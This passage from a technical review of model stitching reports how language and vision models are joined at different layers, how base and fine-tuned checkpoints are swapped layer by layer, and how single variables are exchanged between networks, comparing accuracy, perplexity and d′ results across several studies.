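| 25 layers of Pythia, then 7 of RWKV | 59.6% | 69.9% | – | – |

With five layers of Pythia as the sender, the stitched model's accuracy on both question sets was statistically indistinguishable from RWKV's own. But its cross-entropy penalty was 0.12 nats on Alpaca and 1.38 nats on WikiText.

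The adapter is responsible for much of this. When Kotama and colleagues replaced it with an affine map fitted to WikiText, perplexity fell from 45.00 to 21.73, cutting the penalty to 0.65 nats. When they passed Pythia's own activations through the adapter and back into Pythia after layer 5, with no contribution from RWKV, accuracy on SciQ fell from 81.0% to 74.8%. That drop is 6 of the 10 points that Pythia loses when RWKV is the sender.

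Similarity scores predicted these results poorly. Linear CKA between layers at the same depth averaged 0.05, consistent with the low debiased values between other language-model families. Yet affine maps explained about half the variance of the other model's activations on new text. With RWKV as the sender, the adapter explained 55% to 58% of the variance at each of four cuts, while SciQ accuracy fell from 70.9% at the earliest cut to 51.1% at the latest. Kotama and colleagues recognize that stitching can succeed between networks that rely on different information, and they do not claim to have found a general semantic space.

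### Vision foundation models

Mai and colleagues mainly joined DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, with SigLIP2, which was trained on images paired with text. They later added CLIP and DINOv3.

The usual ways of fitting a stitching layer worked badly at early cuts. With direct matching, the stitching layer reproduced the receiver's activations at the cut almost exactly, but the outputs of the receiver's last layer were far from normal. The frozen layers in between apparently amplified the small remaining error. Those layers also hinder task loss matching, because its gradient has to pass through them.

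To address this, they matched the receiver's final activations, which requires no labels, before training on the task. The table shows accuracy on satellite photographs with DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP2 as the receiver. The last two rows are controls in which the same kind of trainable layer joins a network to itself.

| | Cut after layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
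| Task loss only | 25.1% | 39.4% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| Match activations at the cut, then task loss | 33.1% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Match final activations, then task loss | 51.7% | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| Control, SigLIP2 into itself | – | 50.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| Control, DINOv2 into itself | – | 41.5% | 59.7% | 69.9% |

Linear probes on the intact networks reach 53.5% for SigLIP2 and 46.7% for DINOv2. The stitched network has an apparent gain of 18 points over its receiver at layer 22. In the control, SigLIP2 gains 15 points from the extra trainable layer alone, so DINOv2 contributes the other 3.

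At layer 6, the stitched network beats the better control by 9 points, but this comparison is less reliable because the controls were not well fitted. Both controls score below the probes on the intact networks, even though a stitching layer that left the activations nearly unchanged would have done about as well as the probes. The 9-point gap is therefore probably larger than what DINOv2 adds.

Mai and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of animals and aircraft. Across the three datasets, three cut points and two stitching directions, 16 of the 18 stitched networks beat both controls. The other two, both on aircraft, fell short by half a point or less.

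The stitching layer worked almost as well even without images from the task. Mai and colleagues fitted one to the final activations on 1.1 million general images, then trained only a linear probe on the stitched network's output. With a cut after layer 22, accuracy on the satellite photographs was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% when they fitted the stitching layer on satellite images. This makes it unlikely that the layer works by learning to classify the images in one dataset, though only two of the receiver's 24 layers remain after that cut.

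Some systems that answer questions about images run two vision models side by side. They also used stitching to reduce the resources these systems need. Sharing the first 14 layers between CLIP and DINOv2 kept 84% of the second model's benefit with 39% of its added resource use.

### Checkpoints that need no stitching layer

Two models that started from the same pretrained weights may be similar enough to join directly. Brown and colleagues tried this with the fine-tuned BERT models whose accuracy on HANS varies widely. They took the ten best and the ten worst, joined them two at a time and measured accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs. Accuracy barely fell until the sender supplied more than three quarters of the layers. Beyond that point, joining a good model to a bad one lowered accuracy considerably, while joining two of the same kind did not. CKA also showed a difference between good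 and bad models in these late layers.

*Represented but misread* applies the technique to base models and their fine-tuned versions to find out where in the network fine-tuning changed a behaviour. One behaviour was judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The measure is the sensitivity d′, defined as

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that the model rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text, and z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the two kinds of text apart, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a negative d′ means the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like. The other behaviour was judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

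| Version of Apertus (32 layers) | d′, authorship of textbook summaries | d′, negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | −0.87 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | 4.15 |
| First 8 layers base, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 | 4.15 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, the rest base | −0.50 | 1.21 |

For authorship, the first eight layers determine the result, which suggests that fine-tuning changed more than how the last layers produce an answer. The result was similar in OLMo 2, where the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to lower the base model's score from −0.12 to −0.48, about the level of the fully fine-tuned model. For negated statements, fine-tuning corrected the model's judgments mainly in layers 9 to 16. With the first 12 layers taken from the base model, d′ fell to 1.33, and with the first 16 it fell to −0.94.

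The authorship result needs caution because some joined models scored outside the range of the two originals. A single fine-tuned layer followed by 31 base layers gave a d′ of 0.73, better than either original model. Joined models rarely scored outside the range on a control task about general facts, but the models did well on that task, so small disturbances could do less harm. On short chat messages, early base layers again removed the effect of fine-tuning, but early fine-tuned layers did not produce it.

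Models with similar average loss can also differ widely in a particular behaviour. The joined Apertus models differed by at most 0.11 nats in average loss, but their d′ for authorship ranged at least from −0.50 to 0.73.

*Represented but misread* found a CKA of 0.97 or higher between base and fine-tuned models at the words of the text, but treats this as weak evidence of similarity because it compares only 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions without correcting for bias. Under those conditions, unrelated activations would score about 0.94 if their variance were equal in all directions. Swapping activations between the models at selected positions was more informative. After layer 16, replacing the activations at the words of the text changed nothing, but replacing those at the question that follows the text transferred the whole effect of fine-tuning.

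### Exchanging a single variable

Grant narrows the exchange further, to a chosen part of the activation vector. Suppose network A has received seven symbols and network B three, and each has to output as many symbols as it received. The aim is to move only the count from A to B.

1. Rotate each network's activations with its own matrix, Q_A or Q_B, so that the count occupies the first few coordinates.
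2. Replace those coordinates in B with the ones from A and leave the rest of B's activations alone.
3. Rotate back and let B continue. The exchange succeeds if B now outputs seven symbols.

In symbols, with D selecting the coordinates to exchange,

new h_B = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

The rotations are trained so that each exchange produces the output it should. Training includes exchanges between two inputs to the same network, which makes the rotations less likely to put irrelevant activity in the exchanged part.

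Whole-layer stitching needs only one state that leads to each answer. Exchanging only the count tests whether two networks store it in interchangeable form. Grant compared networks trained to repeat the count, round it to a multiple of three, or give its remainder after division by four. Exchanging the count worked within each network, but much less well between networks trained on different tasks.

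He also fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to produce either toxic or non-toxic text. Exchanges worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. But two non-toxic models did not match each other significantly better than they matched toxic ones, so the method is not yet a reliable test for toxicity. It also requires the researcher to know the correct output after an exchange, which is easy for counting but hard for open-ended text. The exchanged part may also contain irrelevant activity.

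### Comparing the numbers

| Study | What the fit minimises | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, GeLU and SoLU | Next-token loss | Next-token loss |
| Chen and colleagues | Error in each model's activations | Next-token loss |
| Kotama and colleagues | Reconstruction error and distance in a shared space | Accuracy and perplexity |
| Mai and colleagues | Error in final activations, then task loss | Accuracy |
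| *Represented but misread* | Nothing, since there is no stitching layer | Sensitivity and perplexity |
| Grant | Error in the output after an exchange | Accuracy after an exchange |

The language-model results are not comparable across studies, even in nats, because the studies use different texts. The penalty on familiar text can be a tenth of the penalty on unfamiliar text, as with the two architectures above. Converting the losses into training compute would need a separate scaling law for each receiver and kind of text.

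The safest comparisons keep the receiver, the data and the fitting method fixed and vary only the sender or the cut. Comparing the two directions of one pair is harder because the receiver changes, and one receiver may be easier to fit than the other. The fitting method alone can matter as much as the choice of networks. Refitting the map from Pythia to RWKV on WikiText lowered the penalty by 0.73 nats, slightly more than the difference between the largest and smallest penalties that Chen and colleagues found across three model families.
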